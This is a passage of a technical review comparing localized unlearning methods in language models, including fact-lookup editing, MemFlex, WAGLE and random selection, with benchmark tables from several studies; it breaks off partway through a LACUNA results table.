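Training lowered the probability of the right sport on the "Fact:" prompt, while the model also trained normally on the remaining athletes and on general text. Guo and colleagues then asked about the same athletes in multiple-choice questions, with football, baseball, basketball and golf as the options. They also trained a random selection of weights, all the MLPs, and the whole model. The table, from the first version of the paper, gives Gemma-7B's accuracy after forgetting either every basketball player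 or 16 athletes from all three sports.

| Weights trained | Basketball, trained prompt | Basketball, multiple choice | 16 athletes, trained prompt | 16 athletes, multiple choice | MMLU after forgetting 16 athletes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 94.1 | 93.4 | 61.4 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 89.1 | 91.0 | 61.2 |
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 11.0 | 3.4 | 17.5 | 61.5 |
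| Random | 95.2 | 82.2 | 93.8 | 88.3 | 61.2 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 0.3 | 28.1 | 59.9 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 20.3 | 39.1 | 54.0 |

The clearest result is on basketball facts. After training the components selected by attribution patching, the model never gave the right answer on the trained prompt but still chose the right option 77% of the time in a multiple-choice format. Training the lookup MLPs caused the same forgetting on the trained prompt and also lowered multiple-choice accuracy to 11%.

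But a model could do well on the basketball task without forgetting any particular athlete. All the athletes to forget play basketball and none of the athletes to keep do, so the model could just never answer "basketball". Its 11% accuracy is well below the 25% expected from guessing, which fits a model that avoids the answer better than one that doesn't know it. The scores also come from basketball players left out of training, so the training must have suppressed something the players share.

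Forgetting 16 athletes from different sports is a better test because a model can't pass it by suppressing one word. Models trained on the regions chosen by output tracing barely forgot the facts even on the trained prompt, so their high multiple-choice scores are not evidence that the forgetting was shallow. Every run in this version used the same learning rate and 50 training steps, which may have been too little training for some regions.

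Training all the MLPs is a more informative comparison, because it did remove the 16 facts on the trained prompt. Multiple-choice accuracy was 28%, close to guessing, and the MMLU score was 1.6 points lower than after training the lookup MLPs alone. Training only the lookup MLPs therefore has a much smaller advantage over training all the MLPs than over output tracing. Training the whole model was clearly worse, as accuracy on the athletes to keep fell to 57%, compared with 97.5% after training only the lookup MLPs.

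A later version of the paper partly fixed the problem with training strength. Guo and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for causal tracing, lookup and the whole model, and used these rates for the other regions. They chose settings by accuracy on the trained prompt and on general text, without using the multiple-choice questions. The main task in this version was to replace the sport of each of 16 or 64 athletes with one of the other two sports. All regions did about equally well on the trained prompt. On the multiple-choice questions, however, models trained in the lookup region gave the new sport at least 40 percentage points more often, averaged over the three models, than those trained in the causal-tracing region or without localization.

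This is better evidence for choosing the lookup layers, but the tuning may have put the whole-model runs at a disadvantage. A learning rate just high enough for the trained prompt could be too low to change the answer in other formats. For 64 athletes in Gemma-7B, the selected rate was $2\times10^{-6}$ for the whole model and $10^{-5}$ for the lookup MLPs. In Gemma-2-9B, however, the whole model had the higher rate. When the task was to change every athlete in one sport to golf, the regions performed about equally, though the lookup layers did slightly better on multiple choice.

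### A second dataset with varied facts

CounterFact pairs facts on many subjects with false replacement answers. It has no small set of categories to train probes on, so Guo and colleagues located fact lookup with path patching, which corrupts a single connection between two parts of the model and measures the effect on the answer. They first found the attention heads and MLPs that act directly on the answer, then selected the earlier MLPs that affected the answer most through those parts. In Gemma-2-9B, the selected MLPs were in layers 3–5, 7–10 and 14–17.

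This procedure still measures changes in the output, but only along certain paths. So the CounterFact experiment compares two ways of tracing effects on the output, and it contrasts output tracing with lookup less sharply than the sports experiment does.

The next table shows the results of Guo and colleagues' replacement of 16 facts in Gemma-2-9B. Whichever weights they trained, the model never gave the original answers when prompted with the trained wording, which makes the other columns easier to compare. The MLP counts are calculated from the number of weights they report in each region.

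| Weights trained | Lookup MLPs included | Extraction MLPs included | Old answer, multiple choice | Old answer, paraphrase | Other facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1 of 11 | 6 of 10 | 94.4 | 28.6 | 97.4 |
| Causal tracing | 4 of 11 | 3 of 10 | 48.1 | 3.2 | 97.3 |
| Lookup MLPs | 11 of 11 | 0 of 10 | 29.5 | 3.5 | 96.5 |
| All MLPs | 11 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 39.0 | 8.3 | 92.7 |
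| Whole model | 11 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 41.1 | 10.4 | 92.0 |

The first three rows support Guo and colleagues' explanation. As the region includes more lookup MLPs and fewer extraction MLPs, the model gives the old answer less often in the new format. The 9.5-point difference between the lookup MLPs and all the MLPs is less certain, because it amounts to about one and a half facts out of 16.

Causal tracing also did much better here than on sports. It matched lookup training on paraphrases, and four of the MLPs it selected were lookup MLPs. Lookup training was still the most robust in multiple choice when averaged over all three models in the later version. Changing 64 facts in four successive batches of 16 was slightly more robust in multiple choice than changing them all at once.

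### Relearning the original sport

If training only stopped a model from extracting facts it still stored, teaching it some of the forgotten answers should bring back the others. In the later version, Guo and colleagues retrained the model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. They retrained for 20 steps with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices instead of the original weights. Up to 63% of the held-out answers came back after edits based on causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup MLPs.

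A model with no information about these athletes would be right about 33% of the time by guessing among three sports. A score of 20% suggests that the lookup-edited model often kept giving the false sport it had learned. This shows the edit lasted, but replacing a fact with a false one is different from removing it.

Lookup also beat simpler choices by less than its lead over causal tracing suggests, because causal tracing did much worse than almost every other choice. Lookup was still the best, but Guo and colleagues describe the whole model, all MLPs, random weights and random MLPs as competitive in this test.

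The first version reported a similar advantage on basketball after retraining on just two players, Boris Diaw and Jae Crowder. The later version rejects whole-sport relearning as a test, because a model that relearns that some players play basketball can reasonably infer it for the rest. With half the players in the retraining set, every model recovered completely. On CounterFact, no model recovered more than 7% of the held-out facts. Only the athlete edits therefore give a useful comparison.

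Guo and colleagues also tried to recover the edited facts with soft prompts, which are trainable vectors added to the end of a prompt. They optimized the vectors on half of the facts and tested them on the other half. The attack mostly failed, but in Gemma-2-9B it recovered more than 60% of the athletes' original sports after edits based on output tracing, compared with less than 40% after edits to the lookup MLPs, all the MLPs or the whole model.

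### Probing for the old sport

To look for knowledge the model no longer expressed, Guo and colleagues trained probes on the unedited athletes and applied them to the edited ones. After edits based on output tracing, the probes still predicted the original sport with almost 100% accuracy in some early layers. After edits to the fact-lookup layers, accuracy for the original sport fell steadily toward zero from earlier to later layers, while accuracy for the new sport rose toward 100%.

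Part of this difference follows from the architecture. The state after layer 8 depends only on weights up to that layer, so an edit confined to later layers can't change what a probe reads there. In Gemma-7B, both output-tracing methods favored late MLPs on sports facts. Probes could still read the facts in early layers after these edits, which confirms that the edits left the looked-up facts in place, but any late edit would have had the same result, regardless of how the layers were chosen. In Gemma-2-9B, training the whole model, all MLPs or random MLPs was competitive with fact-lookup editing on the probe test.

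A score near zero means that the direction that normally indicates an athlete's sport now indicates the new one, but the original sport could remain in another direction, which probes trained on unchanged athletes would miss. In the first version, Guo and colleagues trained the probes on data that included 8 of the 16 edited athletes and tested them on the other 8. Those probes could detect a new direction shared by the edited athletes, but 8 examples are very few for finding one.

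Rupa and Andy (2026) warn in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* that training against a two-class probe can reverse its reading, so that it gets nearly every label wrong. An accuracy of 10% is then as informative as 90%, because flipping the answers turns one into the other. They recommend reporting the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy, and comparing it with the score from shuffled labels.

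Rupa and Andy trained a probe to tell passages a model had memorized from close paraphrases, then tested it on a memorized passage it had not seen. In a small transformer trained to recite one sentence, the probe was still 100% accurate after each of five unlearning methods. Because probes can also pick up differences other than memorization, they subtracted the accuracy of a probe that separated two sets of unmemorized paraphrases. The remaining advantage averaged 0.32 in the language model Pythia-70M, but it was still 0.19 in a copy with random weights, which had memorized nothing.

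A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the signal the probe reads. When Rupa and Andy removed the probe's direction at one layer of Pythia-70M, the probe's advantage there dropped from 0.64 to 0.16, but the average log-probability of the memorized tokens fell by at most 0.116, or about an 11% drop in each token's probability. The probe results in the athlete experiments are more convincing because the tests with relearning and changed question formats support the same conclusion.

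### Mechanism, depth and size

The lookup region differs from the regions it outperformed in location and, in some cases, size, as well as function. For sports facts, the lookup region is a block of early MLPs, whereas output tracing often selects late MLPs and some attention heads. Guo and colleagues gave the regions chosen by output tracing, lookup and random selection the same number of weights, but all the MLPs and the whole model are much larger. They also repeated the tests with masks that set a chosen number of weights to zero. At equal mask sizes, unlearning in the lookup region was still more robust to multiple-choice questions, so the number of changed weights is unlikely to explain its advantage.

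The masks give weaker support to the claim that output tracing acts mainly on extraction. On CounterFact, with about 6 million weights set to zero, the attribution patching mask covered 0.14% of all extraction MLP weights and 0.12% of all lookup MLP weights. Its region contained only one of the 11 lookup MLPs, but the mask covered 1.35% of that MLP's weights, compared with 0.24% of the weights in the six extraction MLPs. Training evidently used lookup weights heavily when it could, so the shortage of lookup MLPs in the region matters more than any tendency of the training to act on extraction.

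Depth is harder to rule out. Methods that chose layers by trial also ended up near the lookup range, including RMU, which used layers 5 to 7 of Zephyr-7B. Fang and colleagues used causal tracing and found that early MLPs had the largest effects in Zephyr-7B, the opposite of what Guo and colleagues found in Gemma-7B. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) notes that patching results depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt, divide the model into parts and measure the output. Knowing that a method uses causal tracing, for example, is therefore not enough to predict which layers it will pick.

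Identifying the lookup layers takes some judgment. For sports, Guo and colleagues looked for a rapid rise in probe accuracy rather than applying a fixed cutoff. They also left out attention heads after layer 2, although some of these heads affected how well the probes could read the sport. *Where Identity Lives* (2026), which studies unlearning people's identities in models that handle images and text, combines causal tracing with weight transplantation and a test of interference. Such checks could reduce reliance on any single method for locating a fact.

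Sports facts are also unusually easy to locate, because the answer for each athlete is one of only three options, and a probe can learn all three from other athletes. Hazardous biology knowledge consists of many linked facts and procedures, with no short list of answers. CounterFact is more varied than the sports facts, but it still tests isolated facts with short answers.

Gemma-2-9B could be used to test whether the lookup mechanism matters separately from depth. Its CounterFact lookup region excludes layers 6 and 11 to 13, which lie between layers that Guo and colleagues selected. Training the MLPs in those four layers, and separately the four in layers 7 to 10, would compare sets of the same size at similar depth. If the lookup explanation is right, training the excluded layers should give clearly worse results on multiple-choice questions.

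## Neuron and weight scores against random selection

Guo and colleagues chose whole MLPs to train. Other researchers choose smaller parts. They score value vectors, single weights or small modules by how much each seems to matter for the forget set, and train only those with high scores. The natural control is to train the same number chosen at random, and it has proved difficult to get better results than this by using scores.

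### Activation size times value-vector length

The simplest score follows from the view of an MLP as a sum of value vectors. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, score neuron $i$ on a memorized text of $T$ tokens by

$$A_i=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}|m_{i,t}|\,\lVert v_i\rVert,$$

where $m_{i,t}$ is the neuron's activation when the model predicts token $t$ and $v_i$ is its value vector. This is the average length of what the neuron adds to the running state. A neuron with activations of 2, 0 and 1 on three tokens and a value vector of length 3 scores 3. The score has no term for the retain set, so a neuron that is highly active on all text also ranks high.

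Chang and colleagues tested this score and four others in two ways. First, they trained models to recite a sentence about something that became known only in 2021, after the models' original training data ended. They let training change only a randomly chosen 0.1% or 1% of the value vectors. All five found the changed vectors far more often than guessing would, though activation size was the weakest overall.

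Second, they took texts that models had memorized in their original training, switched off the top-scoring 0.5% of neurons in each layer, and counted how many tokens the models still predicted correctly. The table shows the drop in accuracy for Pythia-6.9B, in percentage points.

| How they chose the neurons | Target text | Other memorized texts |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete (learns which neurons to switch off together) | 57.7 | 14.7 |
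| Integrated gradients | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Activation size | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The neurons these scores select evidently matter for the target text, but also for other texts. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model may use the same neurons to memorize several related passages.

### MemFlex and the direction of gradients

MemFlex is designed to avoid such shared parts by also using the retain set. *To Forget or Not?* (Tian, Liang and colleagues, 2024) introduced it along with KnowUnDo, a benchmark that tests whether a model can forget some facts about a person or book and keep others. For example, the model should forget an invented author's home address but remember the author's awards.

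The method selects whole modules of the model in four steps:

1. Replace the answers to the forget questions with random ones and compute the gradient of the prediction error.
2. Repeat this five times and average the gradients, which gives $g^{f}$ for each module.
3. Do the same with the retain questions to get $g^{r}$.
4. Select the modules where $\cos(g^{f},g^{r})<\mu$ and the size of $g^{f}$ exceeds $\sigma$.

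The first condition is meant to exclude modules where forgetting would disturb retained facts, and the second selects modules that forgetting would change a lot. Tian and colleagues set $\mu$ between 0.92 and 0.96, depending on the model and task, so a module fails the first condition only if its two gradients are within about 16 to 23 degrees of each other. Many modules with substantial overlap could therefore pass.

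MemFlex then runs gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set, updating only the selected modules. The table compares MemFlex with training that applies the same two losses to all the trainable modules of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | Private facts forgotten | Public facts kept | Copyrighted content forgotten | Permitted content kept |
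|---|---|---|---|---|
| All modules | 90.4 | 66.0 | 99.9 | 63.6 |
| MemFlex | 83.0 | 81.8 | 100.0 | 80.2 |

On copyrighted content, MemFlex scored 17 points higher on retention at equal forgetting. On private facts, it retained more but also forgot less. Tian and colleagues trained MemFlex at a learning rate of 0.0003 and the other methods at 0.00005, and they did not test randomly chosen modules. The gain could therefore come from the learning rate, from training fewer modules, or from choosing the right ones.

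### WAGLE's score for single weights

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, score each weight separately. They ask how much the unlearning loss would change if a weight $\theta_j$ grew by a small fraction. If nothing else moved, the change would be proportional to $\theta_j g^{f}_j$, where $g^{f}_j$ is the gradient of the unlearning loss for that weight. They also assume that the model then readjusts to keep its retain loss as low as possible. With a simplified description of that loss, the readjustment adds a second term:

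$$S_j=\theta_j\,g^{f}_j-\frac{1}{\gamma}\,g^{r}_j\,g^{f}_j.$$

Here $g^{r}_j$ is the retain gradient and $\gamma$ represents the curvature of the retain loss, which Jia and colleagues treat as the same for every weight.

The value of $\gamma$ largely determines what the score measures. Jia and colleagues set it to $10^{-6}$ for TOFU and WMDP. Suppose a weight of 0.02 has a forget gradient of $10^{-5}$ and a retain gradient of $10^{-6}$. The first term is then $2\times10^{-7}$, and the second is $10^{-5}$, which is 50 times as large. At this setting, the second term dominates unless the retain gradient is less than a millionth of the weight. Jia and colleagues rank weights by the magnitude of the score. If they mean its absolute value, a weight ranks high whenever both gradients are large, whether changing it would help or harm retention.

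WAGLE worked best when training could change 80% to 95% of the weights, far more than the word "localization" suggests. At 80%, the selection favored early to middle layers, as well as MLPs and the parts of attention that carry content.

Unlike Tian and colleagues, Jia and colleagues compared their selection with a random one. Each cell below gives average forgetting, then average utility, for Llama-2-7B-Chat on TOFU. The best value for both is 100. Preference optimization trains the model to answer forget questions with phrases like "I don't know".

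| Loss | All weights | Random weights | WAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 51.6 / 81.2 | 49.5 / 80.9 | 53.5 / 81.3 |
| NPO | 95.8 / 56.2 | 95.5 / 42.3 | 96.0 / 61.9 |
| Preference optimization | 72.3 / 88.9 | 71.9 / 87.7 | 74.2 / 89.4 |

WAGLE scored best of the three on both measures for every loss, but five of its six leads over the runner-up were under two points. Its large lead over random weights under NPO is suspicious because freezing a random 5% to 20% of the weights should make little difference, yet it lowered utility by 14 points compared with training all of them. Utility under NPO may be very sensitive to the training settings, which would make WAGLE's six-point gain over training all the weights weaker evidence for its selection method.

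In Zephyr-7B, WAGLE with gradient difference lowered accuracy on hazardous biology slightly more than training all the weights did (to 32.2%, compared with 33.9%) and left MMLU accuracy much higher (55.3%, compared with 44.6%). Jia and colleagues report no results for random selection on that test.

### Random value vectors on TOFU

These papers mostly compared methods at a single point in training. Lee and colleagues instead compared whole trade-offs, using Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B. They fine-tuned both models on TOFU, then applied NPO to make them forget 10% of its authors. They restricted the NPO updates to either the 10% of value vectors with the highest scores or a random 10%.

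In the table, AUES covers the whole trade-off, and MU95 measures forgetting at a 5% loss of utility. Higher is better for both, and the best possible MU95 is 0. The random rows are averages over three selections.

| Value vectors trained | Llama AUES | Llama MU95 | OLMo AUES | OLMo MU95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | −20.37 | – | −21.10 |
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
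| Activation size | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

The scores did not improve on random selection, which did best in every column. Some of its leads were too small to be meaningful. On Llama, it beat WAGLE by 0.004 in AUES, less than the standard deviation of 0.005 between random selections. On OLMo, its lead over WAGLE in AUES was 0.065, with a standard deviation of 0.001.

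None of the models forgot well by this standard. Even −14.13 is far from 0, so a statistical test could easily distinguish every model from one that had never seen the forgotten authors.

The scores probably did worse partly because the vectors they select have more influence on the model's output in general, so changing them disturbs both forget and retain answers. Lee and colleagues adjusted the learning rate until each method had removed nearly all the forget answers. Random vectors needed a rate of $6\times10^{-5}$, while those chosen by activation size or WAGLE needed only $10^{-5}$. The damage to other memorized texts in Chang and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this explanation. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because WAGLE and random selection used the same rate in a later run with 5% of the vectors.

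To make the comparison possible, Lee and colleagues had to adapt two of the methods. MemFlex was designed to select modules and WAGLE to select weights, but here both had to select value vectors. For WAGLE, they averaged the scores of all the weights in a vector. Their formula keeps the signs, so large positive and negative scores can cancel out. They therefore ran three further tests of WAGLE on Llama, and in the last of these they used its original procedure for individual weights:

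| Test | AUES, random | AUES, WAGLE | MU95, random | MU95, WAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of value vectors, NPO | 0.521 | 0.526 | −14.34 | −16.82 |
| 10% of value vectors, RMU | 0.493 | 0.498 | −18.95 | −19.15 |
| 80% of individual weights, NPO | 0.536 | 0.532 | −11.40 | −13.54 |

In its original form, WAGLE did about as well as random selection on AUES and worse on MU95, clearly so in the two NPO tests. The adaptation therefore doesn't explain WAGLE's poor result. The original form of MemFlex was not compared with random selection.

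The conflict with Jia and colleagues' results may come partly from how each group measured forgetting. Jia and colleagues' average includes a score that rises as the model treats forget authors more differently from retain authors. MU95 is higher when the model more closely resembles one trained without the forget authors. Forgetting too aggressively could therefore raise Jia and colleagues' score while lowering MU95.

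*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) uses a similar control for classifiers. It compares the weights that have the largest forget gradients to an equal number of random weights, at the same learning rate. According to its title, the choice of weights does not explain the forgetting.

### Planting facts in known value vectors

Random selection could win simply because the scores miss the vectors that store the facts. Lee and colleagues removed this possibility by deciding in advance where the facts would go:

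1. Fine-tune all the weights on the retain authors only. The result is the reference model, which is what perfect unlearning should produce.
2. Pick 10% of the value vectors at random and train the model on the forget authors, changing only those vectors. This is the known region.
3. Unlearn the forget authors by changing either the known region or a different random 10% that shares no vectors with it.

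If knowing where facts are stored helps unlearning, the known region should give better results than the other. Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with five pairs of regions and four losses. The losses were NPO, RMU, weighted gradient ascent (WGA), which gives more weight to tokens the model predicts confidently, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the original answer.

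| Model and loss | AUES, random | AUES, known | p-value | MU95, random | MU95, known | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, WGA | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.61 | −10.33 | −10.00 | 0.46 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.71 | −9.45 | −8.56 | 0.31 |
| Llama, DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.66 | −13.26 | −13.60 | 0.68 |
| Llama, RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.37 | −13.75 | −13.64 | 0.39 |
| OLMo, WGA | 0.609 | 0.605 | 0.64 | −13.88 | −13.77 | 0.56 |
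| OLMo, NPO | 0.638 | 0.639 | 0.52 | −14.19 | −14.33 | 0.72 |
| OLMo, DPO | 0.561 | 0.568 | 0.36 | −13.62 | −13.52 | 0.57 |
| OLMo, RMU | 0.437 | 0.439 | 0.62 | −12.95 | −13.62 | 0.57 |

The known region did better than the random one in nine of the 16 comparisons, about as often as expected by chance, and no p-value was below 0.3. In a smaller test on LUME, a set of invented personal records such as phone numbers and e-mail addresses, the AUES was 0.482 for the known region and 0.473 for the random one (p = 0.44).

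A high p-value doesn't prove that two regions are equally good, and these p-values are hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues computed them by shuffling points between the two trade-off curves and counting how often the shuffled curves differed as much as the real ones. But the points on a curve aren't independent, because they all come from mixing the same two models. The variation between the five runs is more useful.

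For NPO, a rough calculation from that variation puts the known region's true advantage in AUES between −0.025 and 0.013 on Llama, and between −0.010 and 0.012 on OLMo. Five runs therefore rule out a large benefit under NPO, but not a small one. The range is wider for WGA on Llama, where the advantage could be as large as 0.035.

The p-values don't reflect a pattern in the MU95 results for NPO. On Llama, the average absolute difference between the two regions was 0.90, and the difference between their averages was 0.89. If Lee and colleagues paired the runs, the known region must have done better, or practically as well, every time for these numbers to be so close. A paired t-test would then give a p-value of about 0.05 instead of 0.31. On OLMo, both numbers were 0.14, but the random region did better. The choice of region may have small real effects, but they don't consistently favor the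 region where the facts were learned.

RMU is a weaker test of the known region than the other losses. It targeted layer 21 of 32 in both models, so its forget loss could not change the planted vectors in later layers, which make up about a third of the total.

### Matching the reference model's outputs

Lee and colleagues considered another explanation for the tie. Most unlearning losses only push the model away from the old answer and don't specify what the value vectors should become, so training might not benefit from targeting the right location. To test this, they replaced the unlearning loss with one that pulls the output of every MLP toward the reference model's output.

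This should favor the known region, because restoring its vectors to their earlier values would reproduce the reference model exactly. Yet training random regions in Llama brought the MLP outputs about as close to the reference as training the known region did. The paper plots the trade-off curves for one known region and three random ones but doesn't tabulate the scores.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose two neurons in a layer have activations of 2 and 1 on a question about a forgotten author. Planting the fact added 0.5 to one coordinate of the first neuron's value vector, so that coordinate of the MLP's output is too high by 1. Subtracting 0.5 from the same coordinate of the first vector corrects the output, but so does subtracting 1 from that coordinate of the second vector, which leaves the planted change in place.

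The two repairs affect other text differently. If the activations on a retain question are 0 and 3, the first repair leaves the output correct, while the second makes it 3 too low. With only two neurons, the random region would do much worse. But 10% of Llama's value vectors is about 1,400 per layer, and training can spread the correction across all of them so that its side effects on retain text mostly cancel.

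This also explains why good localization mattered so much when Chang and colleagues switched neurons off. Switching off a neuron only removes what it already contributes, so switching off random neurons had almost no effect. Training, however, can give a random neuron a new contribution that cancels the fact.

### How far the result reaches

The experiment refutes the assumption that a good trade-off between forgetting and retention requires changing the vectors where a fact was learned. A good trade-off is therefore not evidence of accurate localization. If a method works well on TOFU when it trains certain neurons, the facts could still be stored elsewhere in the model.

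This result doesn't show that training either region leaves equally little of the planted information in the model. Lee and colleagues froze the known region while training the random one, so every planted change was still in the weights at the end. Further training might bring the answers back just by weakening the correction learned in the random region. Lee and colleagues did not test relearning, but Boglioni and colleagues have since run attacks that try to recover personal data planted in known weights. Such tests matter because, in Guo and colleagues' athlete experiments, regions that tied on the trained prompt differed greatly after relearning.

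The tie also doesn't settle whether the function of a region matters. Lee and colleagues scattered both regions at random across all layers, so the two had the same mixture of early and late neurons. Comparing them therefore can't reproduce Guo and colleagues' contrast between fact lookup and extraction, or show which layers to choose.

Planting is artificial in other ways too. The models learned the forget authors last, in a small set of vectors, while ordinary training can change every weight and may organize facts differently. Lee and colleagues chose 10% partly because the model could then learn the authors about as well as with all its weights, and they hoped this would make the result more general. They left out attention, following the view that MLPs store most facts. They report no run in which unlearning could change all the weights, so their results don't show whether restricting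 unlearning to any small region is worthwhile.

### Overlap between forget and retain knowledge

The way a model arranges its knowledge can affect unlearning, even if the choice of region within a given model makes little difference. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six small language models on the same Wikipedia articles but separated biology from other subjects to different degrees. They did this by using selective gradient masking for between 0% and 100% of the training steps, depending on the model. This method reserves a few neurons and one attention head in each layer for biology. Training on biology articles updates only these reserved parts, and the model processes some of the other articles without them.

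Wybitul and colleagues then unlearned biology from each model without using any information about the reserved parts. At the same amount of forgetting, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much performance on other subjects as the least separated one, with both WGA and RMU. With a third method, which pushes the weights away from their original values while training on the retain set, the least separated model lost about 1.3 times as much as the most separated ones, but the error ranges overlapped. The same ordering held for medicine, chemistry and earth science, the subjects closest to biology, with WGA and the third method, but was less clear with RMU.

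The masking also concentrates biology in a small set of weights, so the experiment changes both where the knowledge is stored and how much it overlaps with other knowledge. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change overlap alone. One way to separate the two would be to repeat Lee and colleagues' comparison in these models, unlearning biology once in the reserved neurons and heads and once in an equal number of others.

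## Personal data planted in known weights

Boglioni and colleagues tested whether facts are harder to recover when unlearning targets the weights that store them. They used LACUNA, which they released in July 2026: two language models with invented people's personal details planted in known weights, and a set of tests for removing those details. They conclude that targeting the right weights removes more of the information and that the removal lasts longer. This seems to contradict Lee and colleagues, who found that unlearning worked equally well in known and random regions.

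### Planting the details

The people come from PANORAMA, a collection of 9,674 invented profiles whose details appear in mock encyclopedia articles, social media posts, forum discussions, reviews and marketplace listings. Boglioni and colleagues divided 1,200 of these profiles into six groups and assigned each group its own 5% of the maskable weights, which include all weights except those in the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two layers. They picked the weights one at a time at random, so each group's share is scattered across the attention and MLP weights of the remaining layers.

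They then continued pretraining two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. The training data contained 4.3 billion tokens of general text, 1.4 billion tokens about the profiles, and 2 billion tokens of questions and answers about them. General text could change every weight, but text about a profile could change only the weights assigned to that profile's group. For example, if an unrestricted update from a text about someone in group 2 would change one of group 2's weights by 0.003 and one of group 4's by 0.005, training would apply only the first change.

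Three groups are meant to be forgotten and three to be kept, so the details to forget occupy 15% of the maskable weights and the details to keep occupy a different 15%. With only 1% or 2% per group, neither model memorized enough to be useful.

The tests cover e-mail addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's license numbers. For each field, Boglioni and colleagues chose 200 people whose details the model could recite, half to forget and half to keep. The details to keep always belong to a different field from the details to forget, because some methods forgot poorly when both came from the same field. This makes the task easier, because a model could pass by never giving out anyone's e-mail address, just as a model could pass Guo and colleagues' basketball test by never answering "basketball".

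### Localization precision

LACUNA's new measure is localization precision, the chance that a randomly chosen storage weight scores higher for change than a randomly chosen other weight. Storage weights here are the 15% that hold the details to forget. If $s_i$ is the score of a random storage weight and $s_j$ that of a random other weight, then

$$\text{precision}=P(s_i>s_j)+\tfrac12\,P(s_i=s_j).$$

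Statisticians call this quantity the AUC. A method that changes all weights alike gets 0.5, and the maximum is 1.

Suppose unlearning changes two storage weights by 0.9 and 0.3, and three other weights by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a storage weight with one of the other three. The storage weight changed more in five of them (all but the pair 0.3 and 0.5), so the precision is 5/6, or 0.83.

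The size of the change is only one possible score. Another asks whether unlearning reversed what planting did:

$$s_i=-\,\Delta^{\text{plant}}_i\,\Delta^{\text{unlearn}}_i.$$

If planting raised a weight by 0.04, the score is 0.0012 when unlearning lowers the weight by 0.03 and −0.0012 when unlearning raises it by another 0.03. A third kind of score subtracts the change that the same method makes in a comparison model with nothing planted in those weights. Boglioni and colleagues also combine all the scores with a simple classifier. They report whichever score gives a method its highest precision, so low precision is unlikely to come from an unlucky choice of score.

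Because the storage weights are scattered, it is almost impossible for methods that select layers or modules to get a high value. About 15% of the weights in any large module are storage weights, so a method that changes one module evenly gets 0.5 however well it chose the module. To do better, it would have to pick out the right weights within each matrix. Boglioni and colleagues also tried planting data in whole neurons and attention heads, and the models memorized it about as well. They chose scattered weights because these require no assumptions about a model's architecture, but whole neurons and heads would have been a fairer test of methods that select layers or modules.

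### The methods compared

SimNPO is a version of NPO that needs no copy of the original model. Its forget loss can be written as

$$L_{\text{SimNPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_f\Big[\log\big(1+e^{\delta}\,\bar p^{\,\beta}\big)\Big],\qquad \bar p=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}.$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, so $\bar p$ is the geometric average of the token probabilities, and $\delta$ is a margin that strengthens the unlearning update. SimNPO slows down as $\bar p$ falls, whereas NPO slows down as the answer becomes unlikely compared with the original model. With LACUNA's settings ($\beta=10$, $\delta=1.5$), the factor multiplying the gradient is 1.22 when $\bar p$ is 0.9 and 0.009 when it is 0.5. Dividing by length keeps long answers from looking forgotten just because they have many tokens. SimNPO also trains on the details to keep, and it can change any weight.

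AlphaEdit, a method from model editing, changes the matrices of value vectors in layers 4 to 8, a choice based on earlier causal tracing. It allows only changes that leave the MLP's output on retained knowledge unchanged. Suppose two neurons have activations of (1, 0) on every retained question and (1, 0.1) on a question to forget. AlphaEdit can then use only the second neuron, and must change its value vector by ten times the desired shift in the output. If the activations were the same on the retained questions and the question to forget, no allowed change would work. This fits what Boglioni and colleagues found in tuning, where AlphaEdit could not separate forget and retain questions that shared a format.

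The other methods are MemFlex, which selects modules by comparing gradients, and an oracle, which is given the 15% of weights that hold the details to forget. The oracle uses gradient difference and changes only those weights.

### Forgetting, retention and utility

The table shows the percentage of answer tokens that the model still predicted correctly for details it was supposed to forget. Lower is better.

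| Model | Field | AlphaEdit | MemFlex | SimNPO | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | E-mail address | 63.2 | 36.8 | 17.7 | 1.6 |
| 1B | Phone number | 39.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 6.3 |
| 1B | Birth city | 56.6 | 0.0 | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| 1B | Driver's license | 64.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 7B | E-mail address | 37.1 | 1.6 | 9.8 | 1.6 |
| 7B | Phone number | 29.5 | 9.9 | 1.1 | 11.0 |
| 7B | Birth city | 46.5 | 0.3 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
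| 7B | Driver's license | 14.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

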